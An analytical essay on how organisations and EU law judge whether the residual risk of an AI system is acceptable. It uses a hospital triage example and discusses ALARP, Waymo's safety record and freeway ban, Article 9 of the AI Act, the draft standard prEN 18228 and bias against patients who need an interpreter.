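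Tilting the calculation towards safety makes sense because the organisation usually pays for the safeguard, while someone else suffers the harm. The tilt also allows for error, since the hospital knows the cost of extra staff much better than it knows how many harms they would prevent. According to the UK's Ministry of Defence (2019), HSE ignores the size and finances of whoever has the duty. A hospital that can't afford a reasonably practicable safeguard would therefore have to do without the software.

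The tilt can lead the hospital to choose the less effective safeguard, though. If the night nurses would prevent two harms for the same €3 million, and the hospital can afford only one measure, spending the money on the review prevents fewer harms than spending it on the nurses. ALARP works best when the hospital compares all the safeguards it could buy and starts with the ones that prevent the most harm for the money.

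It also relies on a sound estimate of the benefit. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the nurse, the review may prevent far less than one serious harm a year. If it prevented less than half a harm a year, its cost would exceed three times its benefit, and ALARP would no longer require it. A test with planted errors would show how often the reviewer catches an error that the nurse missed.

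HSE expects organisations to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates show. For example, a factory must guard the moving parts of a machine even if workers use it for only a few minutes a day. New hazards may have no recognised good practice, in which case organisations have to rely more on their own assessment. Hospitals using AI triage are probably in that position.

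### As far as technically possible

The technical-possibility test excludes cost. The hospital must add the second review because it is technically possible, and nobody has to put a price on a patient's injury. Excluding cost makes the test hard to manipulate and gives suppliers a reason to develop better safeguards, since customers have to buy them.

It is hard to know when to stop adding reviews. Suppose, optimistically, that the hospital could keep adding them for €3 million each, and that each one prevented half of the remaining harms.

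| Review | Serious harms prevented per year | Value of the benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | €2m | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | €1m | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | €0.5m | 6 |
| Fifth | 0.125 | €0.25m | 12 |

A plain cost-benefit test would justify none of these. ALARP with a factor of 3 would require the second review and, barely, the third, while a factor of 10 would add the fourth. Under the technical-possibility test, the hospital would need all of them, then a sixth and a seventh. HSE's example is furniture makers having to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

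Besides its cost, every review takes time, and urgent patients would be waiting while clinicians rechecked the list. After a few rounds, the delay could well do more harm than the errors. EU medical device law deals with this by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that the Act's duties on high-risk systems amount to a form of ALARP.

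### Benefit against risk

Doctors often accept large risks for large benefits. An operation that kills one patient in a hundred may be the best option for someone who would otherwise die within months. A fixed ceiling on risk would forbid it, so medicine needs a test that takes the benefit into account.

Under ISO 14971, a medical device manufacturer first compares each residual risk with criteria it has set. If a risk doesn't meet those criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may, as a last step, consider whether the benefits of the device's intended use outweigh that risk. If they don't, the risk remains unacceptable.

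The order matters because a maker could otherwise use a product's great usefulness to justify a danger it could easily have removed. In the hospital's case, if the 2 serious harms failed the criteria, the software's usefulness could not justify leaving out a practicable second review. Someone would still have to decide whether a review costing €3 million is practicable, which is much the same question as under ALARP.

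Benefit-risk analysis works well for surgery because the same patient takes the risk and gets the benefit. In triage, some patients may bear the risk while others benefit. Suppose the software shortened the waits of 50,000 patients a year by ten minutes each, saving more than 8,000 hours in total, while 2 patients suffered serious harm. The hospital has no obvious way to weigh hours of waiting against injuries, and most of the patients who save time are not the ones in danger. The comparison is easier if the hospital counts only benefits to urgent patients, such as faster treatment for heart attacks.

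### No worse than what it replaces

The software with a nurse check causes 2 serious harms a year and nurses alone cause 4, which is enough to make the software's residual risk acceptable under the comparison test. Refusing the software would leave the hospital with 4 serious harms a year, so demanding near-perfection can itself lead to deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, makes this argument on its safety page. It cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that deploying automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

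A poor baseline makes the test too easy. If the hospital cut its nursing staff until nurses alone caused 7 serious harms a year, software that caused 6 would pass. The hospital should compare the software with a properly staffed department, or with the best alternative it could buy for the same money. The test also gives no reason to improve a system that has passed, which is why it doesn't require the second review.

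### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo has unusually good data for comparing its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

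Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles blocking Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere too. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

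The 82% is consistent with the ban because it covers only ordinary streets. Waymo left freeways out of the comparison because it had driven too few miles on them. Its average was therefore good evidence about streets, where the department let the service continue, but very little evidence about freeways.

A crash rate for freeways might not have helped much either. Waymo pointed out that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added to the crash rate, but the cars still put workers in danger by driving through construction sites. The department also stressed that the cars had done this repeatedly, despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. A hazard that returns after an attempted fix is a reason to doubt that the company has it under control,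 even if it has hurt few people so far.

A reasonable argument against the ban is that some passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Nobody has enough data to show whether they are, and the department put the burden of proof on Waymo. To return, the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

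Averages can hide large differences even on the roads they cover. IIHS found that the rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the 4% increase was probably due to chance. Differences between types of crash look more reliable. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths alone.

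The baseline is also open to dispute. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating the effect on today's roads, but it is a low standard for a machine that cannot get drunk. Waymo uses a sober, attentive driver as the benchmark in its collision-avoidance tests, but says it can't do the same with real crash rates because nobody records how many miles such people drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re tried another demanding baseline, human drivers in newer cars, which made little difference to the result. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

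Fitzgerald (2026), in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, would prefer a comparison with public transport, citing an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. This is a strong argument about how a city should spend its money, or about passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus, but a weaker one about people who would have driven. Fitzgerald also objects that robotaxis add traffic. At Waymo's crash rates, though, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to cause more injury crashes.

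Before each software release, Waymo uses its own acceptance criteria to decide whether its cars are safe enough, rather than treating the 82% as proof. The hospital also needs to make this decision separately from the overall result, because software that halved serious harms overall might still repeatedly misjudge patients with one rare heart condition, or fail one group of patients more than others. The hospital could keep the software for most patients and send those with the heart condition straight to a nurse, much as California closed the freeways to Waymo and left the streets open.

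### Who chooses the test

HSE describes its boundaries between acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable risk as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" that took account of what the people affected value as well as what is practicable. Parliament discussed the Canvey Island risks before ministers called them tolerable. Few AI systems get that kind of public attention. ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and Waymo sets its own criteria. Teichmann notes that the AI Act has no numerical thresholds for harms to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators have to work out what is acceptable.

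The organisation that would pay for a safeguard therefore often chooses the test for whether the safeguard is necessary. If the hospital chose plain cost-benefit over ALARP, it would save €3 million a year, and one more patient a year would suffer serious harm. Choosing between the tests means deciding how much other people's safety is worth, which arithmetic can't settle. Patients have a good claim to take part in that decision.

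An organisation that copies a regulator's numbers should still be able to explain why they suit its own circumstances. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues observe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's framework. But HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions, and warned organisations that wanted to imitate it to allow for their different circumstances. HSE still publishes the document as its inspectors' approach, and says it would not expect the average employer to look at it. The limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from HSE's work on nuclear power stations, so a hospital that adopts it should be able to explain why it suits emergency patients.

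The hospital's board should make the choice, after consulting patients and the nurses who do the checking, rather than the software company, which has a product to sell. The board can combine tests, as HSE's framework does with a ceiling, a weighing of costs and benefits, and good practice. The hospital could require the software to stay below a ceiling, cause fewer serious harms than a properly staffed team of nurses, and have every safeguard needed to meet ALARP. The ceiling and the comparison would protect patients from a system that is too dangerous, and ALARP would make the hospital keep improving one that passes both. Under these rules, with a factor of 3, the hospital would have to buy the second review.

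### Setting the criteria before seeing the results

An organisation that chooses among the six tests after seeing its results can nearly always find one that its system passes. Suppose the hospital expects its nurses to catch 80% of errors, but they catch only 70 of 100 planted ones. The estimate rises from 2 serious harms a year to 3. A manager who wants the software can point out that 3 is still fewer than 4. If nurses had caught only 55%, the estimate would have been 4.5, and the manager could have switched to the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, calculated over all patients. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, but if the manager can use either, almost no result would stop the purchase.

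If the board had decided beforehand to allow no more than 2.5 serious harms a year, the software would have failed at 3. ISO 14971 likewise requires manufacturers to put their criteria in the risk management plan before they evaluate the risks.

If the board sets a numerical limit, it should decide in advance whether the best estimate or the upper end of the range must meet it. The hospital's original estimate was 2 serious harms, with a range of about 1.3 to 2.9, so the best estimate meets a limit of 2.5 but the upper end does not. Using the upper end is safer for patients and gives the hospital a reason to run a larger test. The board should also fix the value of a serious harm, the disproportion factor and the group of patients whose risk it will calculate, because changing any of these can reverse the result.

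Waymo follows part of this advice for its crash comparisons. It says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and makes each comparison only once it expects to have enough miles for a meaningful result. This makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. It would be even more valuable for companies to publish their criteria for approving a release before they apply them.

Criteria set in advance can turn out to be wrong. The hospital might discover a type of harm that nobody had considered, or a new safeguard might make a lower limit realistic. HSE expects standards to change with knowledge and public expectations, and treats its own limits as guidelines. The board can tighten its criteria at any time with little danger of abuse. If it wants to relax them, it should record the reason, get the agreement of someone who gains nothing from the launch, and apply the new criteria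 only to a fresh test.

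## What the EU AI Act requires of residual risk

The hospital's board can set its own rules for accepting a risk, but the software company must also judge the risk before selling the system. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable.

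The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, makes risk management a continuous process that lasts as long as the system does. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It also estimates the risks from foreseeable misuse, such as busy nurses following the ranking without checking it. Once the system is on sale, the provider evaluates any further risks that monitoring reveals. It must then adopt measures against the risks it has found. The July 2026 regulation postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Article 9.

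### Two judgements and an unnamed judge

Paragraph 5 requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall residual risk, which is all the system's residual risks judged together. Suppose the company set a limit of 2.5 serious harms a year from its system at the hospital. Wrong rankings cause 2 and the faulty update causes 0.6 on average. Each is within the limit, but the total of 2.6 exceeds it, so the overall residual risk would not be acceptable.

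The Commission's 2021 proposal applied the judgement on each hazard to "any" residual risk. The final text changed this to "the relevant residual risk" without defining "relevant", so a provider might leave out hazards it considers trivial. The judgement on the whole system limits the effect of leaving them out, because it still covers trivial risks, which can add up to a serious one.

The proposal also expressly applied both judgements to foreseeable misuse, but the final version of the paragraph does not. Providers would be unwise to rely on this omission, because paragraph 5 still requires them to reduce the risks they have evaluated, including those from misuse. A nurse's overreliance on the software may be the largest of the misuse risks.

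The provider, which is responsible for the whole process, almost certainly judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. Teichmann takes "judged to be acceptable" to imply a duty to give reasons. The provider should be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them. An authority that disagreed could challenge those reasons but would have no official figure to compare them with.

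### Design, controls and information

The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The triage company could stop the software from ranking a patient whose blood pressure reading is missing, add an alarm for waiting patients who get worse, and warn hospitals that rankings are less accurate for patients who use an interpreter.

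VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, says that Article 9 sets no order of priority among such measures. That seems too strong, because the controls are for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. A company that could remove a danger by redesigning its software should not just add an alarm. The place of information is less clear, since nothing in the paragraph makes it a last resort. It should be one, because a warning about interpreters is easy to write but protects nobody if the nurse on duty has not read the manual.

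The words "technically feasible" apply only to design and development. Controls must be "adequate" and are required only "where appropriate", which leaves more room to consider cost. The €3 million a year for the hospital's second clinical review would pay for staff rather than a software change, so even a strict reading of "technically feasible" would not settle whether the hospital needs the review.

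The Act requires a company to reduce risk as far as feasible and also to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable. If the best software anyone could build still caused 10 serious harms a year after the nurse check, the company might be unable to sell it. A company whose residual risk is already acceptable still has to make feasible improvements to the design.

### Risks the provider cannot reasonably reduce

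Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or "adequate technical information". The company cannot hire nurses for the hospital, so it should not have to answer for every risk that understaffing creates. But it can reduce some of that risk by telling the hospital how many rankings a nurse can check properly in an hour.

Read literally, paragraph 3 excludes from Article 9 any danger that nobody could reasonably reduce through design or information. Oddly, the provider would then not have to judge whether the dangers that are hardest to reduce are acceptable. Teichmann instead assumes that nobody should deploy a system if the best available measures cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level. This assumption fits the Act's purpose better, and the separate judgement on the system's overall residual risk gives it some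 support in the text. A careful provider would list any risk it had excluded under paragraph 3 and show the list to the hospital, which may be the only party left to consider those risks.

### Thresholds set before testing

Before selling the system, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently. This is a narrower, legal version of the advice to set criteria before seeing the results.

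Suppose the triage company decides that its software may rank no more than 1 patient in 1,000 too low. If the software makes 50 such errors among 50,000 patients, it just meets the threshold. The number of patients harmed also depends on how many of these errors the nurses catch, but Article 9 does not require the company to connect the error rate to the number harmed.

The company could connect them by working backwards. If it would accept 2 serious harms a year, and one in five uncorrected errors causes serious harm, it can allow 10 uncorrected errors a year. If nurses catch 80% of errors, the software can make 50. If they catch only 60%, it can make no more than 25, and the threshold should be 1 in 2,000.

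Article 9 also has no rule on what happens after a failed test. A provider could set a looser threshold, repeat the test and point out that it had again chosen the threshold in advance. An assessor should therefore ask to see every threshold the provider has used, with dates.

### The argument against "as far as possible"

The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this rule was unworkable. Their argument has five premises:

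1. The rule left no room for cost. Its wording followed EU medical device law but omitted that law's condition about the balance of benefit and risk. In 2010 the Commission had objected when the medical device standard treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, and a later European edition of the standard ruled out economic considerations.
2. A provider can always add one more safeguard, so a rule that ignores cost does not tell it when to stop. The bodies that certify medical devices reported this uncertainty after the standard changed.
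3. Companies stop anyway, and the rule encourages them to hide their reasons. One consultant advised manufacturers to put the economic impact of risks in a separate document.
4. Certifiers then accept "state of the art" measures as proof, a vague term that seems to mean current good practice in industry. Industry can change its practice for commercial reasons. In January 2023, for example, news emerged that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, in order to keep up with OpenAI.
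5. Safeguards can cost the public something too, by making a useful system more expensive or less effective. Medical triage is one of the uses where Fraser and Bello y Villarino see both great benefits and high risks.

They concluded that providers should weigh costs and benefits openly and resolve uncertainties in favour of safety. They suggested ALARP (reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable") as a possible compromise, and wanted regulators and affected people to help decide which risks are acceptable.

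They also took seriously the main objection to their approach, that technologists would make difficult value judgements while their employers had an interest in cheap answers. A strict rule at least makes clear that the regulator will not tolerate "cowboys". They replied that a strict rule still requires value judgements, but leaves them to standards bodies, which may have less right to make them than regulators do.

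The second premise is the strongest, as the hospital's endless extra reviews showed. The evidence for the third is weaker, because a consultant's advice shows that some companies might have wanted to hide their calculations but does not show how many did. Weighing costs openly does not settle when to stop reducing risk either. HSE's disproportion factors range from just above 1 to 10, so two providers could weigh the same costs and stop at different points. But an inspector could see which factor each had used and dispute it, which is an advantage over a hidden calculation.

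### What lawmakers changed

The European Parliament proposed amendments in June 2023 that would have achieved much of what Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted, but lawmakers adopted only some of them.

| Question | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a residual risk acceptable? | When "judged acceptable" | When "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | When "judged to be acceptable" |
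| How far must design reduce risks? | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Must the provider weigh measures against the system's benefits? | No mention | Yes | No mention |
| Do outsiders take part in the judgement? | No mention | Experts and stakeholders, when relevant | No mention |

The limit in paragraph 3 came almost word for word from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The final text therefore uses "reasonably" in several places, but not in the sentence on which residual risk is acceptable.

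### Does cost count now?

Suppose the triage company could redesign its software to prevent one of the hospital's 2 remaining serious harms, at a cost of €8 million a year. The hospital values preventing that harm at €2 million, so the redesign would cost four times its value. The company could leave it out under ALARP with a factor of 3, but would have to do it if "technically feasible" excludes cost.

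Teichmann would let providers take cost into account. He cites Recital 64 in the Act's preamble, under which providers' measures should be "proportionate and effective", and Article 9(4), which calls for an "appropriate balance" in implementing them. He also thinks the expected level of safety rises with the state of the art, so if competitors found a way to do the redesign for €1 million, the company could no longer defend leaving it out.

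Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the whole Act weighs possible harm against a system's purposes and the burden of regulation, including the burden on companies' freedom to do business. This explains well why the Act bans some systems and leaves others alone, but it is weaker support for a provider that wants to save €8 million, because lawmakers may already have struck the balance when they wrote Article 9. Consistent with this doubt, *Truly risk based regulation of artificial intelligence* traces the preamble's reference to proportionality to a principle that concerns legislation.

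The wording favours a stricter reading, because a redesign can be feasible even when it is very expensive. Parliament proposed the phrase "reasonably judged" and a weighing of measures against benefits, but lawmakers adopted neither. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which remains in another article of the Act, as equivalent to ALARP, although the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices.

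One argument against the strict reading is that lawmakers removed "as far as possible" from Article 9, which would be strange if they wanted to keep its strict meaning. Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw it as an advantage of Parliament's phrase that it had no history of being interpreted literally. A second argument, based on paragraph 3, is too broad. If a company could claim that it cannot "reasonably" reduce a risk because the only remedy costs €8 million, the risk would fall outside Article 9 altogether, and the company would not have to judge whether it was acceptable.

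The duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the question will stay open for some time. The safest course for a provider is to make every feasible design change that prevents serious harm, and to record its reasons in full if it rejects one because of cost. A cost only modestly greater than the benefit would be a poor reason under either reading.

Paragraph 10 lets the provider of software that is also a medical device combine the Act's risk management with the procedures that medical device law already requires. The provider can then keep one set of documents, but device law has its own benefit-risk test, and combining the procedures does not settle which law's test prevails if the results differ.

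### The draft standard, prEN 18228

A technical standard might have filled the gaps in Article 9. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one, and they published a draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), for comment in May 2026. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that systems that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

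Under the draft, the provider reduces the risks and evaluates whether what remains is acceptable, taking account of the state of the art. The provider must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two triage companies could both follow it, one with a limit of 1 serious harm a year and the other with a limit of 5.

The draft defines an acceptable risk as one that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", which does little to narrow the choice. Surveys or public consultation might reveal something about those values, and the draft describes consultation as useful for setting criteria. But society has no known view on how many triage errors are too many, and the company that needs an answer has a commercial interest in what it is.

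The draft explicitly excludes risks faced by organisations. Unlike ISO 31000, it always counts a patient's injury, even if the injury costs the provider nothing. A provider therefore cannot meet the standard by relabelling its ordinary business risk register.

The table of contents outlines the procedure. Management sets a policy for establishing the criteria (clause 4.2.2). The provider then follows one process to set criteria for individual residual risks (4.4.2) and another for the overall residual risk (4.4.3). After applying its safeguards, it evaluates each residual risk (9.3), checks that its risk control is complete (9.4) and evaluates the overall residual risk (10). One annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, and another covers fundamental rights.

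VDE describes a process in which safe design comes first, protective measures second, and information and training last. This order is stricter than the one in Article 9. If the overall residual risk is acceptable, the provider documents the residual risks and discloses them in the instructions for use. Otherwise, the provider may not put the system on the market.

### When the standard will be ready

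The drafting committee finished its draft of the standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, opened on 7 May 2026 and ran until the end of July. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties begin.

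That date could slip. A companion standard on quality management failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, an overview from Luxembourg, already lists that standard as published, but prEN 18228 is still under development. The draft already shows that providers will have to write their own criteria, and a provider that waits for the final version before starting would have little time left.

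### Who should decide what is acceptable

Trade unions have influenced the draft from inside the committee. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC commented on an earlier version in June 2025 and wanted the final standards to reflect workers' needs and keep strong safeguards. ETUC has an interest because the standard will apply to systems that employers use to hire and manage people. A harmonised standard is only one way to show compliance with the Act, so ETUC overstates the standard's force when it claims, in CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, that every high-risk system will need to demonstrate conformity with it.

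The draft gives "tolerable risk" as another name for "acceptable risk", although neither Article 9 nor machinery law uses the term "tolerable risk". This definition could restart the unions' dispute over the machinery standard.

A broader criticism is that standards bodies should not make decisions about people's rights at all. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe these bodies' members as typically technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, wants standards to remain technical tools that do not interfere with workers' rights. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* also calls for easier public access to standards. A patient group would currently have to buy prEN 18228 to read all 71 pages. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa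 Anjinho, asked to meet the Commission to discuss whether it has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

The committee is more open than this criticism might suggest. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Registration does not show how much influence these representatives had, and consumer groups usually have fewer experts to send than large companies do.

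The lack of risk levels can also be defended. No single figure could suit both triage and credit scoring, and a committee of engineers that chose one would be making the kind of political decision its critics want to keep away from it. But under the draft the provider chooses instead, and it has even less claim to speak for society than the committee. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers are free to choose how they quantify risk. They are mainly concerned with companies that try to avoid the high-risk category, but a company could also choose a method that makes its residual risk look low.

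Regulators could reduce this problem without setting one limit for everything. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested official guidance, or common specifications from the Commission if standards proved inadequate. For emergency triage, such guidance could fix the baseline for comparison, require providers to count harm among urgent patients only, and give a range of disproportion factors. Providers would still have to use judgement, but hospitals could compare the results.

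### What the hospital can learn from the provider

The 2021 proposal contained a sentence requiring providers to communicate residual risks to the user. The final Article 9 instead refers to the information that Article 13 requires, most of which reaches the hospital in the instructions for use.

According to Teichmann, these instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its performance, and known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. The hospital should therefore learn how often the software ranked urgent patients too low when it was tested, and that nurses may trust it too much. If VDE's account of the draft standard is right, companies that follow the standard will also disclose the residual risks they have accepted, which would restore much of the disclosure set out in the proposal.

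The hospital may still not learn why the company considered those risks acceptable. Article 9 does not require the company to give customers its acceptability criteria, the value it put on a serious harm, or the safeguards it rejected as too expensive. The instructions also cannot cover risks that the company has not found.

More importantly, the company's judgement is about a typical hospital. Under paragraph 5, it must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the "presumable context" of use. Suppose it assumed that nurses would catch 90% of errors, leaving 1 serious harm a year, and judged that acceptable. If the hospital's own nurses catch only 60%, there would be 4 serious harms a year, the same as with nurses alone. The software would then make the hospital no safer, even though the company's judgement could be reasonable and its instructions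 accurate.

The hospital can find this out only if it knows what catch rate the company assumed. Before signing a contract, it should ask for that rate, how many nurses are needed to achieve it, how many patients the company's tests included and which risks the company left out under paragraph 3. It can then run its own test with planted errors and compare the results with the assumed 90%. If the company refuses to disclose the rate, the hospital cannot check the risk it is being asked to accept.

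## Residual risks to fundamental rights

Article 9 requires providers to judge whether the remaining risks to fundamental rights are acceptable, as it does for health and safety. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, education, a fair trial and freedom from discrimination. Accepting a risk to these rights can sound wrong. A surgeon can tell a patient that 1 operation in 100 goes badly, but an employer could hardly say publicly that rejecting 1 applicant in 100 because of their ethnicity is acceptable.

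### Patients who need an interpreter

Suppose 5,000 of the hospital's 50,000 patients need an interpreter. Nurses working alone make errors at the same rate for all patients, but the software with a nurse check ranks urgent patients who need an interpreter too low three times as often as other urgent patients.

| Patients | Wrong rankings per year, nurses alone | Wrong rankings per year, software with nurse check |
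|---|---|---|
| 5,000 who need an interpreter | 2 (1 in 2,500) | 2.5 (1 in 2,000) |
| 45,000 others | 18 (1 in 2,500) | 7.5 (1 in 6,000) |
| All 50,000 | 20 | 10 |

The software halves the total, but only patients who don't need an interpreter benefit. Those who do need one are slightly worse off, with one extra wrong ranking every two years and one extra serious harm every ten years.

The hospital could easily miss this. In a typical year, 2 or 3 of the 10 patients left too low in the ranking would need an interpreter, but even if the error rates were equal, there would be 3 or more in about 7% of years. The 40 errors that nurses correct each year are better evidence. If nurses catch 80% of errors in both groups, about 10 of those corrections would involve patients who need an interpreter. With equal error rates, the average would be 4, and there would be 10 or more in only about 0.5% of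 years.

To find out whether errors also vary with ethnic origin, the hospital would need sensitive data about its patients. The European Union's July 2026 regulation extended the permission to use such data to deployers, because they, like providers, can cause bias. A hospital may now process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must delete the data afterwards. The regulation does not require it to look for bias. Gasiola and colleagues point out that people who assign zero probability to harms they have never observed have a reason to collect little data. For example, a hospital that never recorded which patients needed an interpreter would have no evidence of a problem.

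### The argument that nobody may accept such a risk

A right protects each person even when ignoring it would benefit everyone else. On this view, the 10.5 errors that other patients avoid cannot make up for the extra half an error among interpreter patients, because the benefit goes to different people. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie gives the example of software that wrongly rejects a student, which may infringe the right to education. The system's benefits typically cannot compensate for that infringement.

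The law supports part of this argument, because a violation is unlawful however rare it is. An employer that rejected one applicant in 10,000 because of their ethnicity could not defend itself by pointing to the other 9,999. Small harms count too. In a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to one person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The payment compensated that person but did not make the transfer lawful.

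Taken literally, though, the argument that any chance of an unfair result is unacceptable would also rule out human decisions. Every admissions office wrongly rejects some students, and the hospital's nurses already rank 2 interpreter patients too low each year. An error is also different from a violation, since a hospital that takes proper care and treats its patients equally can still rank one of them wrongly without violating that patient's rights.

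The hospital can therefore accept that some rankings will be wrong. But if its use of the software amounts to unlawful discrimination, having recorded the risk as "accepted" in its risk register will be no defence in court.

An unfair decision, unlike an injury, can sometimes be reversed. A rejected student loses little if an appeal succeeds before term starts, but a lot if it succeeds two years later. The remaining risk is therefore more acceptable when people can find out about a decision and challenge it in time, which triage patients usually can't.

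### The reply from proportionality

European law allows interference with most rights if the interference is proportionate. The interference must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. A court then typically works through four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. Treating urgent patients sooner clearly qualifies.
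2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve that aim. The software does so for most patients, but it makes triage less accurate for those who need an interpreter.
3. **Necessity.** No alternative that works equally well may interfere less with the right.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must justify the interference that remains.

The European Union reasoned similarly in its July 2026 regulation when it banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defended it as prescribed by law, respectful of the essence of both freedoms, and closely tailored to protect other people's rights. For example, the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people.

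Equality law uses a similar test for indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Using the same software for everyone is a neutral rule, but patients who need an interpreter are more likely than other patients to belong to ethnic minorities. Deliberately ranking patients lower because of their ethnic origin would be direct discrimination, for which there is almost no defence.

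A few rights allow no interference, most clearly the Charter's bans on torture and slavery. Probability still matters for these rights, because the Charter forbids deporting someone to a country where they face a serious risk of torture. Officials who use AI to assess asylum claims must therefore judge how large that risk is, but they may not weigh it against the benefit of faster decisions.

### How this differs from probability times severity

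As a group, patients who need an interpreter suffer 0.5 serious harms a year, and other patients suffer 1.5. A manager who ranked risks by expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) would therefore deal with the other patients first, even though each patient who needs an interpreter faces three times the risk.

The probability also depends on how the hospital defines the event. The chance that the hospital ranks a particular interpreter patient too low is 1 in 2,000, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 5,000 interpreter patients in a year is about 92%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several definitions, which would make it harder to pick a definition that makes the risk look small.

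Proportionality also depends on purpose. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except when they are used for medical or safety reasons, even though the same software might be equally intrusive in both cases.

The necessity step makes the biggest practical difference. One extra serious harm every ten years is a small expected loss, and a hospital that multiplies probability by severity might well accept it. But if the hospital could avoid that harm at little cost, it would fail the necessity step, however small the expected loss.

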